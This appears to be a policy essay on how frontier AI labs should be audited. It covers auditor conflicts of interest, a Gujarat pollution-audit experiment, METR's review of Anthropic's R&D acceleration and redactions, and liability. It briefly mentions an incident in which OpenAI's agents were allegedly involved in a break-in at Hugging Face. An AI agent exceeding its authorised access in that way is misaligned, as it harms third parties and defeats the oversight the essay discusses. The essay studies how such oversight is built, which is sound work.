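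An audit's conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch continuously for changes in a model's behavior. For instance, a tool that detects changes in a model's answers could cancel a conclusion about version 4.1 on the day the lab replaced it.

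An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the audit firms, modeled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created. Brundage and colleagues envision a non-profit body that could revoke a firm's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They also want standard contracts, so that labs cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms. Such a body would have had reason to investigate the Delve affair, in which an anonymous writer alleged that auditors signed conclusions that a software company had written for them.

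Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models; UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification; and AIUC, which sells insurance and certificates for AI agents. This was hard to avoid, because the people who know most about auditing AI tend to do it for a living. Their potential conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence about audits from people who don't sell them.

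### Compulsory audits and the Gujarat experiment

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois can enforce this requirement, whereas a company that signed the accord can drop an auditor after a bad report without breaking the law. The accord's voluntary audits give the state a year of experience to learn from. It could check, for example, whether auditors chosen by the labs ever reported a serious failure.

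Some of the best evidence on how compulsory audits go wrong comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state's regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013.

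The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the existing system. At those 233 plants, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Even auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules.

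The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted most. They presumably acted because a regulator with the power to punish them could now see how much they were polluting.

The same conflict of interest applies to AI labs, and random assignment would stop a lab from choosing a friendly auditor. But a technician in Gujarat could get the right answer by putting a probe in the chimney. An auditor can similarly check a lab's record of approvals and release times, but not its opinion that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers. The researchers in Gujarat also introduced all their changes together, except for the bonus, which came a year later, so nobody knows whether the central pool, the random assignment or the repeat visits mattered most.

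Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only half a dozen labs hold secrets worth billions, and few people can audit them. A lab might reasonably object to a randomly assigned auditor who will work for its competitor next year. A regulator could let each lab strike one or two names from a list of approved auditors before drawing at random from the rest.

A state such as Illinois could try the other elements without much difficulty. Suppose six labs each pay $3 million a year into a pool, and the state pays the auditors from it. An auditor tests 100 updates at a lab, and a second team repeats the work on 20 of them. If the auditor wrongly passed 10 of the 100, the second team would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If the auditor wrongly passed only 3, the chance would be about 50 percent. Either chance would be a serious risk for an auditor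 who faced a ban for false reports.

The case for applying the Gujarat example to the accord is least convincing at its final step, which assumes that honest reports lead to better conduct. No regulator enforces the accord, so an honest report would go to a committee of directors, and the company might then do nothing.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR tested how much an outsider can achieve without legal powers. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for analysing data.

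METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the confidential version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

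The public sentence was literally consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. Only someone who had seen the private report could have known how much the wording hid. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

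METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses of the test results gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers would want to examine the evidence themselves because the range is so wide.

The public mostly can't check the records that outside reviewers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

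Anthropic's reason for redacting is a serious one. If a lab has found a way to make AI research twice as fast, publishing the details could speed up the whole industry, which worries many of the people who want audits. But Anthropic itself decides which details to redact for this reason. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". One remedy is to give the full report to the board and a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases, and let the regulator settle disputes about what the public may see.

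Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back.

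Anthropic's arrangements solve only part of this problem. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. In October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access employees have, and it named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Yet METR's work depends on labs granting it access, and METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and free use of their models. Chiodo worries that working so closely with a lab will lead auditors to befriend the people they are supposed to criticise.

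METR's conduct so far suggests that it has stayed independent of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access in the summer, and METR criticised the next report too. Both deserve credit for this, but the auditors in Gujarat who worked under two sets of rules show why outsiders shouldn't rely on good character. An evaluator that depended on one large client for its income might have accepted "not yet by a factor of 2" without criticism.

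### Five answers to who should check

**Self-policing.** Engineers at a lab know their systems far better than any visitor, see problems first and can fix them the same day. Labs also found and published many of the faults described in their own postmortems. President Trump defended self-policing by citing the models' complexity, telling reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start and said it would not be the last thing the companies did. Basu (2026) was less impressed, summing up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

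The argument is strong for faults that drive away a lab's customers, but weaker when the harm falls on other people or when safety work would delay a launch. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

**Public disclosure.** Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of that break-in, argues that it is too early to verify labs' safety claims because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Labs could then learn from one another, which is hard to do in private because they compete. Scientists who gain nothing from faster AI could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell a good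 evaluator from a lenient one, which is impossible if both publish only a verdict.

Publishing the records deals with the question of who audits the auditors better than any other approach. However, labs cannot safely publish everything, and METR's November report shows that the material they must withhold can include most of what matters. A lab could publish the times and versions of all its updates now, but not the details of a weakness it hasn't yet repaired.

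**Private audit.** Auditors can see what the public can't, and a lab can replace a firm that lacks the skills. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because they can examine sensitive information and share reasoned conclusions about it. Without them, the difference between the two versions of its risk report would have stayed hidden. But the Gujarat results suggest that private auditors may report whatever their clients want, and under the accord the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

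A company can't dismiss a government inspector who finds something embarrassing. Inspectors can compel a lab to hand over records and can compare several labs, and they face prosecution if they leak secrets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for his plan to embed evaluators. Gyges replies that those supervisors have authority that a guest like METR lacks.

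More inspections don't always help, though. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues had the regulator inspect some plants twice as often, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspected that the regulator's staff already knew which plants were the worst, so random visits found fewer extreme cases. Inspectors of AI labs would need similar knowledge, and governments would have to pay for people the labs also want to hire. A government can also use inspections to pressure companies it dislikes, and the secrecy of the White House's early-access framework makes this hard to rule out.

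Legal liability makes a lab pay for the harm it causes, so nobody needs to tell it how to review updates. The lab knows its own systems and will look for the cheapest precautions that work, whereas a rule might make it complete required steps that don't improve safety. A small lab with a safe product would not have to pay for an audit. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that robust liability, together with regulation and an end to the race between labs, was the only way to reduce the harm.

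Duball reports that a class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident, and that the plaintiffs argue OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as an excuse. Anthropic warned investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it is unclear which laws apply. Companies can't weigh their precautions against a liability that nobody can estimate, although court decisions may make it easier to estimate over time.

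Liability works worst for the largest harms. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. The precaution is worth $50 million to society, so the lab should take it. But a lab with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to the lab, which has no financial reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap if insurers could cover such a sum, and auditors would again have a role if the premium depended on an audit.

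Victims also have to prove what happened. Someone who became ill after the assistant left out a warning about two medicines would need to know which version gave the answer, who had approved it and what the reviewer had seen. A lab that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep such records briefly or not at all. Congress addressed the same temptation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after Arthur Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation. Requiring labs to keep their change records for several years would cost them little and would help a court as much as an auditor.
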